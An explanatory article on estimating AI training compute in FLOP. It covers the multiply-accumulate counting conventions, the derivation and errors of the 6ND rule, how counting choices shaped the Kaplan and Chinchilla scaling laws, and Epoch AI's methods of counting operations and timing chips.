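# Counting training FLOP: the 6ND rule and Epoch AI's estimation methods

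## What a FLOP is, and whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one or two

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers state it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, and the largest models take more than 10^25. Almost everyone estimates it rather than measuring it, often after training and from outside the company, using either the model's design and the amount of training data or the number of chips and how long they ran. Lawmakers have written FLOP thresholds into AI rules, so the calculation now matters to people who would otherwise have no reason to care about it.

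Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation, as significant digits and an exponent. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Computing x × y + z takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition.

FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed and is often confused with the count of operations. The Oxford English Dictionary defines a "FLOP" as an operation per second, while the Chambers Dictionary defines it as an operation. Many papers write FLOPs for the count and FLOPS for the speed, which differ only in the capitalization of the s. The safest convention is to use FLOP for the count, both singular and plural, and FLOP/s for the speed. Older estimates often use petaflop/s-days, which also measure a count. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

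A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass runs data through the formula to get an output. In training, the software then compares the output with the right answer, and the backward pass works from the output back through the network to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a full training step takes roughly as much as three forward passes. An epoch is one trip through the whole dataset.

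### Why nearly all the arithmetic is multiply-accumulates

When a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is multiplied by a 3 × 2 matrix whose first column is (7, 9, 11), the top left entry of the product is 1 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 11. A computer calculates this with a running sum that starts at 0. It adds 1 × 7 to reach 7, adds 2 × 9 to reach 25, and adds 3 × 11 to reach 58. Each step is one multiplication followed by one addition, a pair called a multiply-accumulate (or multiply-add). The product has four entries, and each takes three multiply-accumulates, for a total of 12.

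In general, multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix gives m × n entries, and each entry takes k multiply-accumulates. The total is mnk multiply-accumulates, or 2mnk FLOP, which is the formula in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. The first addition in each entry only adds to zero, and leaving it out would reduce the count in the small example from 24 FLOP to 20. In a real network, k is in the hundreds or thousands, so the difference is small enough to ignore.

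The forward pass through a fully connected layer, the simplest building block of a neural network, is this product, with the layer's weights as one matrix and the incoming data as the other. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* includes an example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, working on 512 examples at once. Its matrix product takes about 2.1 billion multiply-accumulates, or 4.3 billion FLOP. A layer like this usually feeds into a simple function that acts on each output separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That adds about 2.1 million operations, or one for every 2,000 FLOP in the product. Convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, also break down into multiply-accumulates.

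So whatever somebody decides about the multiply-accumulate, they decide for the whole network. Counting it as two gives almost exactly double the total.

### How numerical analysts went from one to two

Numerical analysts faced this question decades before machine learning researchers did. In their 1978 paper "Nineteen Dubious Ways to Compute the Exponential of a Matrix", Cleve Moler and Charles Van Loan counted a multiplication and an addition together as one flop. Moler's program MATLAB had a command that reported the running total in the same unit. In the 1981 users' guide, Moler defined a flop as one execution of a Fortran statement like S = S + X(I)*Y(I), which included the multiplication, the addition, and the work of finding X(I) and Y(I) in memory.

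Most of the arithmetic in linear algebra occurs in statements of that form, so the statement was a natural unit to count. The definition was meant to reflect, at least roughly, both the arithmetic and the work of moving data.

Gene Golub and Van Loan then popularized the term "flop" through their textbook *Matrix Computations*. The second edition, in 1989, redefined a flop as a single operation. This doubled the count for multiplying two n×n matrices from n^3 flops to 2n^3, although the computation was the same. The new definition quickly became standard. The MATLAB command remained until about 2000, when the program moved to a new linear algebra library and counting flops was no longer feasible.

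Many processors now have a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes S + X × Y in the time of one multiplication or one addition and rounds the result once instead of twice. On those chips, the multiply and add that Moler counted as one flop for convenience are a single operation.

### The same split in machine learning

Machine learning inherited both conventions. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet image classifiers, reports that a forward pass through its 34-layer network takes "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)" and one through its 152-layer network takes 11.3 billion. Under the 1989 textbook definition, which counts each multiply-add as two FLOPs, the figures would be 7.2 and 22.6 billion. The parenthetical makes the unit clear enough, but a reader who sees the figures copied without it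 could undercount by a factor of two.

Software for counting FLOP is no more consistent. *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count*, from Facebook's fvcore library, warns that "Flop is not a well-defined concept" and states that fvcore counts a fused multiply-add as one flop. In its example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, fvcore reports 10,000 flops, whereas Golub and Van Loan's convention would give 20,000.

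In *Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)*, Mirończuk (2025) ran eight such tools on the same image network (a wider version of the 50-layer ResNet) with the same input size.

| Tool | Quantity it reports | Result, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| torchinfo | multiply-adds, forward pass | 14.38 |
| flopth | FLOP, forward pass | 14.42 |
| fvcore | FLOP, forward pass | 14.47 |
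| ptflops | multiply-accumulates, forward pass | 14.45 |
| DeepSpeed | FLOP, forward pass | 28.81 |
| calflops | FLOP, forward pass | 28.81 |
| thop | multiply-accumulates, forward pass | 43.35 |
| PyTorch's built-in counter | FLOP, forward and backward | 86.00 |

Of the four tools that report a forward pass in "FLOP", two give about 14.4 billion and two give about 28.8 billion. The small differences within each group probably come from minor layers that some tools count and others ignore. The thop figure is three times what it should be, and Mirończuk doesn't explain why. PyTorch's own counter gives almost exactly three times 28.8 billion, as expected if the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass and a multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOP.

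People who write FLOP counters can also confuse multiply-accumulates with FLOP. In a developers' thread titled *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a contributor pointed out that the counter being discussed was actually returning multiply-accumulates. Doubling its output made it match the counter in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs.

Chip makers have no such split. NVIDIA counts a multiply-accumulate as two FLOP in its published peak speeds. Its A100, the standard GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) a few years ago, has 108 processor blocks running at 1.41 billion cycles a second and a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Working backwards, each block must complete 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, which gives 108 × 1.41 × 10^9 × 1,024 ≈ 156 × 10^12 multiply-adds per second, or 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s when each counts as two. In the thread *A100* on NVIDIA's developer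 forum, a customer asked whether the company meant FLOP or multiply-accumulates, and the answer was 156 for the additions plus 156 for the multiplications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, also counts two. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's score as 2 × its peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, × the bit length of the inputs, and attributes the 2 to "industry convention".

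Counting a multiply-accumulate as one FLOP has advantages. A chip with a fused multiply-add performs the pair as one instruction, in the time of one operation, so the count matches what the machine does. Counting one also keeps new work comparable with old. Someone who designs an image classifier in 2026 and wants to compare it with ResNet's 11.3 billion FLOPs has to count as He and colleagues did or convert every earlier figure in the table. For many comparisons, the choice makes no difference. The 34-layer ResNet needs 18% of the arithmetic of its predecessor VGG-19 under either convention.

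One argument for counting a multiply-accumulate as two FLOP is that multiplication and addition are each floating-point operations, and it would be odd for the amount of arithmetic in a formula to depend on whether a chip designer has fused them. A stronger argument, at least for training compute, is that estimates need a consistent unit. One of the two ways to estimate training compute starts from a chip's peak speed, and every chip maker counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations when calculating that peak. An estimate based on the model's design must use the same unit so that it can be checked against the hardware. This seems decisive for training compute, and people who estimate it, including Epoch AI's researchers, have mostly settled on two. Vision researchers can still report multiply-accumulates, as long as they label them that way.

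The field is unlikely to settle on one convention soon. In *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate microscope images of cells, and put the training compute of the best one at 118 exaFLOP (1.18 × 10^20). They count a multiply-accumulate as one, "following convention in the machine learning literature", and add that the true figure is about double. A US regulator also cites convention, but for counting it as two. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) count it as two as well in *BARTER*, which presents a way to train image classifiers with less compute by shifting capacity between layers during training. Their fixed budget for one set of experiments, about 15.3 petaFLOP, would be about 7.6 by Jones and colleagues' count, but their headline saving of up to 89% would not change. Both papers state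 which count they use.

### OpenAI's two methods, and what happens when the units mix

In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated how much arithmetic had gone into training well-known AI systems. It is famous for reporting a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2017, with a doubling every 3.4 months. Its appendix on methods describes both of the approaches that estimators still use.

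When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied that count by the number of passes in the run. When it didn't, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each, the training time, and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. From experience, they usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

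Their example of counting operations is the 152-layer ResNet. They start from 11.4 billion multiply-accumulates per image, double them, multiply by 3 for the forward and backward passes, and then by 1.2 million images and 128 epochs:

(11.4 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 0.12 petaflop/s-days (OpenAI reports 0.117). Counting each multiply-accumulate as one FLOP instead of two gives 5.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The 2 × 3 in the calculation is the same 6 as in the later rule, 6 × parameters × tokens.

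OpenAI's other inputs closely match those of He et al., who give 11.3 billion where OpenAI has 11.4 billion. He et al. trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or 153.6 million images, which is exactly OpenAI's 1.2 million × 128. Their figures give a total of 1.04 × 10^19 FLOP. The inputs are therefore good to about 1%, but omitting the factor of 2 would still halve the answer. On a trend that doubles every 3.4 months, that error would shift ResNet by 3.4 months.

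AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning, let OpenAI try both methods on one training run. Counting operations means 0.75 billion multiply-accumulates per image, doubled, times 3, times 1.2 million images, times 90 epochs, for which they report 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The other route starts from the hardware. AlexNet's creators had trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, and taking 5.5 days at 33% utilisation OpenAI arrived at 0.0058. The estimates are 7% apart. (Multiplying out the printed inputs brings them closer still, to 0.0056 and 0.0057.)

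This agreement is a bit lucky. The AlexNet paper gives the training time as "between five and six days", and that range alone puts the hardware estimate anywhere from 0.0052 to 0.0063 petaflop/s-days. The 33% utilisation is also an educated guess. OpenAI warned that estimates from chip time can easily be off by a factor of two, and in some of its other checks the two methods agreed less closely. For Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, it got 0.30 from the operation count and 0.25 from the chips, this time assuming 50% utilisation. For a project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, it got 22 and 31. Still, these gaps are small enough that a missing factor of two would have stood out in most of the checks.

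The factor of two is easy to miss. OpenAI's AlexNet calculation gives the computation per image as "0.75 GFLOPS", and only the later "2 add-multiply" in the same line shows that these are multiply-accumulates. (The capital S adds to the confusion because it usually marks a speed.) A reader who leaves out the doubling gets a total of 0.0028 petaflop/s-days. Two GTX 580s running at peak speed for 5.5 days would have managed 0.0174, so the reader concludes that the cards ran at 16% of peak, when the correct count gives 32%. The 16% is wrong because it divides a number of multiply-accumulates by a peak measured in FLOP.

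Mixing units like this does more harm than using either convention consistently, and it is just as easy to do with current papers. Jones and colleagues report about 500 H100 GPU-hours for their 118-exaFLOP model, which works out to 66 trillion operations per second per chip. That figure has to be doubled to 131 trillion before it is compared with the H100's datasheet, because the paper counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation and the datasheet counts it as two. Someone who makes the same mistake when planning a training run will rent half the chip-hours they need. The opposite mistake is to double a figure from DeepSpeed or calflops, which already count two. Utilisation then appears twice as high as it is, and the error is hard to miss if the chips ran at more than half their peak, because the result exceeds 100%.

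## The 6ND rule: its derivation, its use in Chinchilla and its errors

OpenAI's estimate for ResNet started from the arithmetic for one image, which somebody had to work out layer by layer. Language models allow a shortcut. Nearly every weight in a language model takes part in one multiply-accumulate for each token, so the number of weights is also, roughly, the number of multiply-accumulates per token. Training compute C is then

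C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights on each token, and N then means those.) The shortcut doesn't work for ResNet, because a convolution applies the same weight at many places in an image.

### Where the 6 comes from

The forward pass multiplies a t × p matrix, which holds p numbers for each of t tokens, by a p × q weight matrix. This takes 2tpq FLOP. The weight matrix has pq entries, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token.

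*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size as the forward one. Both use the gradients of the outputs, a t × q matrix showing how much the error would change if each output changed slightly. Multiplying the inputs (turned on their side, p × t) by these gradients gives the gradient of each weight, which training uses to adjust that weight. Multiplying the output gradients by the weights (also turned on their side, q × p) gives the gradients of the inputs, which the layer below needs for its own backward pass. Each product takes 2tpq FLOP, so training takes 2 FLOP per weight per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass.

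Updating the weights also takes arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch, and each batch contains many tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) mostly used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens in total. If an update took 20 operations per weight, it would add about 0.00004 operations per weight per token, compared with 6 for everything else.

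Researchers usually credit the rule to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which measured how a language model's error falls as the model, the data and the compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues write the rule as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of steps, so BS is D, the number of training tokens. Their N leaves out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so the omission changes a compute estimate very little.

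They also give a quick way to estimate N for a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers. Its width, d, is the length of the vector that represents each token. A standard layer has four d × d matrices for attention and two d × 4d matrices for the feed-forward part. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights per layer, so N ≈ 12 × layers × d².

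GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The formula gives 174 billion parameters, against a stated 175 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at roughly 2N "add-multiply operations", but the 2 already counts the addition and the multiplication separately. A reader who took the phrase literally and doubled the figure again would get 12ND instead of 6ND.

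### Attention over long contexts

The weights don't account for all of the arithmetic. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, also multiplies the tokens' own vectors together. For each earlier token, it takes a dot product of two vectors to get a score (2d FLOP), then adds another vector, scaled by that score, to a running sum (another 2d). In a context of n tokens, the average token has about n/2 tokens before it, so this costs about 2nd FLOP per layer. The layer's weights cost 2 × 12d² = 24d². The extra is therefore

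2nd / 24d² = n / (12d)

of what 6ND counts. The backward pass doubles both costs, so the ratio is the same for training as a whole.

For GPT-3, with a context of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 1.4% to the 6ND count. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens and reasonably left the term out. The term matters more now that contexts are longer. For a model of width 16,384, it adds about 4% at 8,192 tokens of context and about 67% at 131,072. If such a model trained entirely at the longer length, 6ND would omit 40% of the arithmetic.

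Many published formulas double this term because they ignore causal masking, which hides later tokens during training so that the model has to predict them. They count every token as attending to all n tokens in the context instead of an average of n/2, so the extra becomes n/(6d). How To Scale Your Model also ignores the mask, but it gets n/(8d) because it assumes a common newer layer with three feed-forward matrices and 16d² weights. With the mask, it would get n/(16d). Both counts can be valid, since some software computes the full square of scores and discards half of them, so the chip does the higher amount of computation even though the model needs only the lower amount.

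*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a September 2026 benchmark of methods for fitting scaling laws, has a fuller formula:

C = 6T × [L × (4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

Here T is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, S the context length, h the width of the feed-forward part and V the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. The terms 4d² and 3dh count the weights in each layer. With h at about 8d/3, as in the benchmark, they again add up to 12d². The 2Sd term is for attention without the mask and is twice Kaplan and colleagues' figure. The dV term is for the output layer, which turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

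For a model with 30 layers and a width of 1,600 (the greatest depth and width the benchmark covers), a context of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,277, the bracket comes to 1.21 billion. The layers' weights contribute 0.93 billion, attention 0.20 billion and the output layer 0.08 billion. With Kaplan and colleagues' N, 6ND would be 23% too low by this count, or 16% too low if attention is masked.

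### Chinchilla's budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they found the lowest error reached at each level of compute across all the training curves. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and found which model size did best at each. They counted FLOP in detail for both.

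The remaining method uses 6ND as the budget itself. They fitted the error, or loss, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model could remove, and the other terms shrink as the model and the data grow. If the budget C is fixed, then D = C/(6N), and a larger model means less data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best N proportional to (C/6)^(β/(α+β)). With their fitted values of 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β, the exponent is 0.46. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49.

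The 6 affects only the coefficient of the fitted power law, so an error of the same percentage for every model wouldn't change the exponent. A percentage error that shrinks as models grow would change it.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule in an appendix. They added up the matrix products in a forward pass, multiplied by 3, and compared the result with 6ND for six models. The ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.10, and they concluded that the difference didn't affect their analysis.

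These ratios don't follow from the published formula, though. With the six models' dimensions, a context of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula reproduces the ratios only if the embedding and output-layer terms are left out, but the appendix says they are included. With both terms, the count for the smallest model (73 million parameters) is about 1.6 times 6ND, not 1.03. Some of that is an overcount, because the formula treats the embedding lookup as a full matrix product. Dropping the embedding term but keeping the output layer still gives 1.3. For the largest model (6.8 billion parameters), even the full formula is within 3% of 6ND. The rule is therefore a good approximation for large models, but the published check understates its error for small ones.

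To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They say it had the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The two budgets differ under both 6ND and the appendix's formula.

| Method | Gopher, in 10^23 FLOP | Chinchilla, in 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
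| 6ND | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| The appendix's formula | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Budget stated in the main text | 5.76 | the same |
| "Slightly more accurate" value in the appendix | 6.3 | not given |

Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher by 6ND and about 20% more by the detailed formula. Either difference is too small to explain why Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher only 60.0%, but it is sizeable for two runs with supposedly equal budgets.

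Hoffmann and colleagues don't explain the 6.3 × 10^23 figure. One guess is that it includes recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per weight per token, which turns 6ND into 8ND. That would multiply the appendix formula's 4.75 × 10^23 by 4/3, giving 6.3 × 10^23.

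### How a counting choice changed a scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier studied the same question and found that the best model size grows as about C^0.73, where Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.5. With ten times the compute, the older result implies a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much data, while the newer one implies increasing both by about 3.2 times. The older result affected how developers used their compute. GPT-3, Gopher and most other large models of the period were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

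Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the practical question of how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. Besides training Chinchilla, they compared two models trained with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, about the best size according to the older law, and the other had 2.80 billion, about the best size according to theirs. The smaller model reached a lower error.

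The reason the two laws differed was less clear. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used the same warmup and decay schedule for every run, no matter how long the run was.

Two papers from 2024 point instead to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute. Kaplan's team left the embeddings out of N because models of different depths then fell on one clean trend. They also left the output layer out of their compute count, although it does a full matrix product for every token. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, suggest that the output layer was left out because many models use the same table for it and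 the embeddings.

The embedding table's size depends on the vocabulary and the width, so it holds most of the parameters in a small model but only a small share in a large one. Among the 16 model sizes that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving out the output layer lowers the count by 94% for the smallest and 8% for the largest.

Their numbers show how this raises the exponent. With the output layer, the smallest and largest models have 5.2 million and 902 million parameters, a 174-fold range. Without it, they have 0.33 million and 826 million, a 2,500-fold range. Suppose the best amount of data also grows 174-fold over this range, so that the true exponent is 0.5. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, compute grows 2,500 × 174 = 435,000-fold, and the same models and data give an exponent of log 2,500 / log 435,000 ≈ 0.60. Their count also understates the compute that small models need, so at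 small budgets the analysis picks models that are too small, which makes the trend steeper still.

Porian and colleagues reproduced the older setup on two text datasets and then corrected it step by step, in over 900 training runs. Each row below includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Change | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
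|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting the output layer is the largest single step on both datasets, accounting for 38% of the total drop on RefinedWeb and 48% on OpenWebText2. The warmup mattered because Kaplan and colleagues had fixed it at 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. That was longer than some small models should have trained for in total, so at low budgets the best run used extra data just to get past the warmup. The last row covers the batch size, the learning rate and a setting of the optimizer, which updates the weights. Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as a cause, made little difference.

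*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains most of the difference between the two laws without training any models. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while its embedding parameters grow linearly. Total parameters are therefore N + ωN^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings, and Chinchilla's list of model sizes gives ω ≈ 47,500. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings make up half the model.

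Pearce and Song put this into Chinchilla's formula for the error and simulated 20 models over Kaplan and colleagues' range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Fitting the simulated runs with the non-embedding count gave an exponent of 0.74, or 0.78 with the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI's attempt to replicate the original fit. So even if Chinchilla's law holds, Kaplan and colleagues would have found about the exponent they reported.

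They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. This is an extreme case, because with a vocabulary of 50,257, most of the parameters in models this small are embeddings, and the runs used contexts of only 16 tokens. Porian and colleagues' experiments used about a thousand times as much compute.

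The papers disagree about how much of the gap counting explains, partly because they try to explain different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues got a raw exponent of 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 because their batches were too large for small models. Pearce and Song account for the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start from the 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the old count and the long warmup, they got 0.717. The share of the gap attributed to each cause therefore depends on the order of the corrections. The counting choice seems well established as a major cause, since the two groups found it independently and by different methods.

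Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. Porian and colleagues count the output layer but not the embedding lookup, which is slightly better for estimating compute. If the embedding and output layer share one table, the two definitions give nearly the same number.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek replaced 6N with a direct count of FLOP per token in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM. It found that this count predicted the error of large models best. As Porian and colleagues describe it, the count includes attention but ignores the mask, which doubles the attention term, and it leaves out the output layer. For the largest model in their set, the result is within 2% of a full count, because the doubled attention term roughly makes up for the missing output layer. For the smallest, it is about a quarter of the full count.

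These errors matter little when estimating the compute of a single large model. Gopher's output layer, for example, holds about 0.2% of its parameters. The errors can mislead when a trend fitted to small models is extended to large ones, and *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (Hog, Mallik and colleagues, 2026) still lists compute accounting among the choices that can make such a trend unreliable. Outside pure language models, the rule can fail altogether. *ScAn-Bench* includes models that match images with captions, which use one network for the image and another for the text, so no single N and D describe the arithmetic. With 6ND as the compute budget for these models, Chinchilla's formula failed to predict the best model size, while a trend fitted directly to the best runs at each level of compute still worked.

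## Epoch AI's two methods: counting operations and timing chips

The 6ND rule works for language models whose developers publish both the model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, written in January 2022 by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn and three colleagues, is a guide to the other cases and expands on the two methods OpenAI used in 2018. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a public database of notable AI models, and researchers use its compute figures to track how fast training runs are growing.

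Epoch records the developer's figure for training compute if there is one, and an estimate otherwise. The guide recommends counting the pretraining of any base model but not the trial runs developers make while looking for a good design, partly because developers seldom report those runs.

### Counting operations

The first method is

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

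where the 3 covers the forward and backward passes together. If nobody has published the forward-pass figure, the estimator adds it up from the guide's table of common layers. A fully connected layer from N inputs to M outputs, for example, takes 2NM FLOP.

A quicker way is to double the number of connections, where a connection is one use of a weight to link an input to an output. The number of connections equals the number of parameters in a fully connected layer, but not in a convolution. One of the guide's examples is a layer that slides 16 filters, each 5 × 5 × 5, across a 400 × 400 image with five channels, moving two pixels at a time. The filters have 2,000 weights in total, and the layer applies each one at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions, which gives 80 million connections and 160 million FLOP. Doubling the number of parameters would give only 4,000 FLOP.

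The guide's table has the right formula for a convolutional layer, 2K²CHWD/S², for D filters of width K moving S pixels at a time across an H × W image with C channels. But its worked example uses 2H²W²CD/S², which gives 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^8. The wrong formula now appears in the layer table of Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*. It can't be right, because it doesn't contain K and so gives the same count for large and small filters. It is the formula for a fully connected layer, which here would join all 800,000 inputs to all 640,000 outputs.

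In the example, the convolution feeds an LSTM, an older type of layer for sequences, which takes 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP per image. The guide omits the LSTM as negligible, although under the correct formula it takes about eight times as much arithmetic as the convolution. The training total should be about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, but the guide gives 7.9 × 10^18, about 700 times as much. The network was invented for a tutorial, so this mistake is not evidence of errors in the database entries. The 2022 table is still the better choice for anyone estimating an image model from the documentation.

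The factor of 3 is also an approximation. In a 2021 study on Epoch AI's website, Hobbhahn and Sevilla worked out when it fails. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, so its backward pass needs one matrix product instead of two, and its backward-to-forward ratio is 1:1. Weight updates raise the ratio. The simplest kind takes 2 FLOP per weight for each batch, so with a batch of one example it takes as many FLOP as a forward pass through fully connected layers, and the ratio approaches 3:1.

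They then checked this with a profiler, a program that records the operations a chip performs. For a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer, the ratio approached 1:1 as they increased the batch size. For one with a single input and most of its weights in later layers, the ratio started near 3:1 and fell towards 2:1. It was roughly 2:1 for several versions of ResNet.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the profiler miscounted some operations and Hobbhahn and Sevilla corrected the results by hand, guided by what they thought it had missed or counted twice. They say they can't rule out a mistake. The ratio follows from the matrix products anyway, though, and large models have many layers and big batches, so 2:1 is a safe assumption for them. (The guide's appendix on recurrent networks still multiplies by 3.5 instead of 3, probably a leftover from an earlier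 estimate. That adds 17%.)

### Timing chips

The second method ignores the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak performance × utilisation

The guide applies it to Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning days of work by one V100 chip. With a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that gives

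2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Chips fall short of their peak speed partly because they can often do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply the numbers. In a cluster they also wait for results from one another, and some matrix sizes leave part of a chip idle. Breakdowns can halt training too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest model on up to 16,384 GPUs, where a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart.

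In 2022 the guide suggested assuming a utilization rate of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The rates it cited as evidence ranged widely, from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, and Meta's 38–43% is near the middle of that range.

The range looks too high for recent mixture-of-experts models, whose layers are divided into many "experts". Each token uses only a few experts, and the chips spend more of their time sending tokens to the right ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of small models, mean utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert per layer to 22.0% with 32. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports similar figures for a much larger model, with utilisation of 21% when training ran smoothly and 18% averaged over all training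 steps.

The number format matters as much as the utilisation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 × 10^12 for 8-bit numbers. Using the wrong peak doubles or halves the estimate. Developers don't always report the format. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, and Epoch reckons that uncertainty about the format and which of the chip's circuits were used could change the estimate fourfold. Datasheets also list higher speeds that assume many of the weights are zero, which the guide advises ignoring for training. The format affects only the peak, since Epoch's database counts an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as one FLOP each.

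A chip may also do more arithmetic than 6ND counts, up to 8ND if the software recomputes the whole forward pass to save memory. Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which leaves out the repeated work, so an estimate from MFU should agree with 6ND. An estimate from how busy the chips actually were can be a third higher. Meta avoided recomputation for Llama 3 at its normal context length, and Reflection avoided it in pretraining but used it for later training on long contexts.

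Developers calculate MFU by counting the model's operations and dividing by the number the chips could have done. Reflection counts 6 × active parameters per token, which leaves out about 2% for attention. Multiplying its MFU by chip-time and peak speed therefore just gives back its own operation count. The two methods check each other independently only if the estimator gets the utilisation from another source.

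A measured utilisation is still much better than a guess if the developer hasn't published an operation count. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured utilisation of about 21% over roughly 235,000 A100-hours of pretraining for an Italian language model. At the A100's 16-bit peak, that comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An outsider assuming 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 7.9 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

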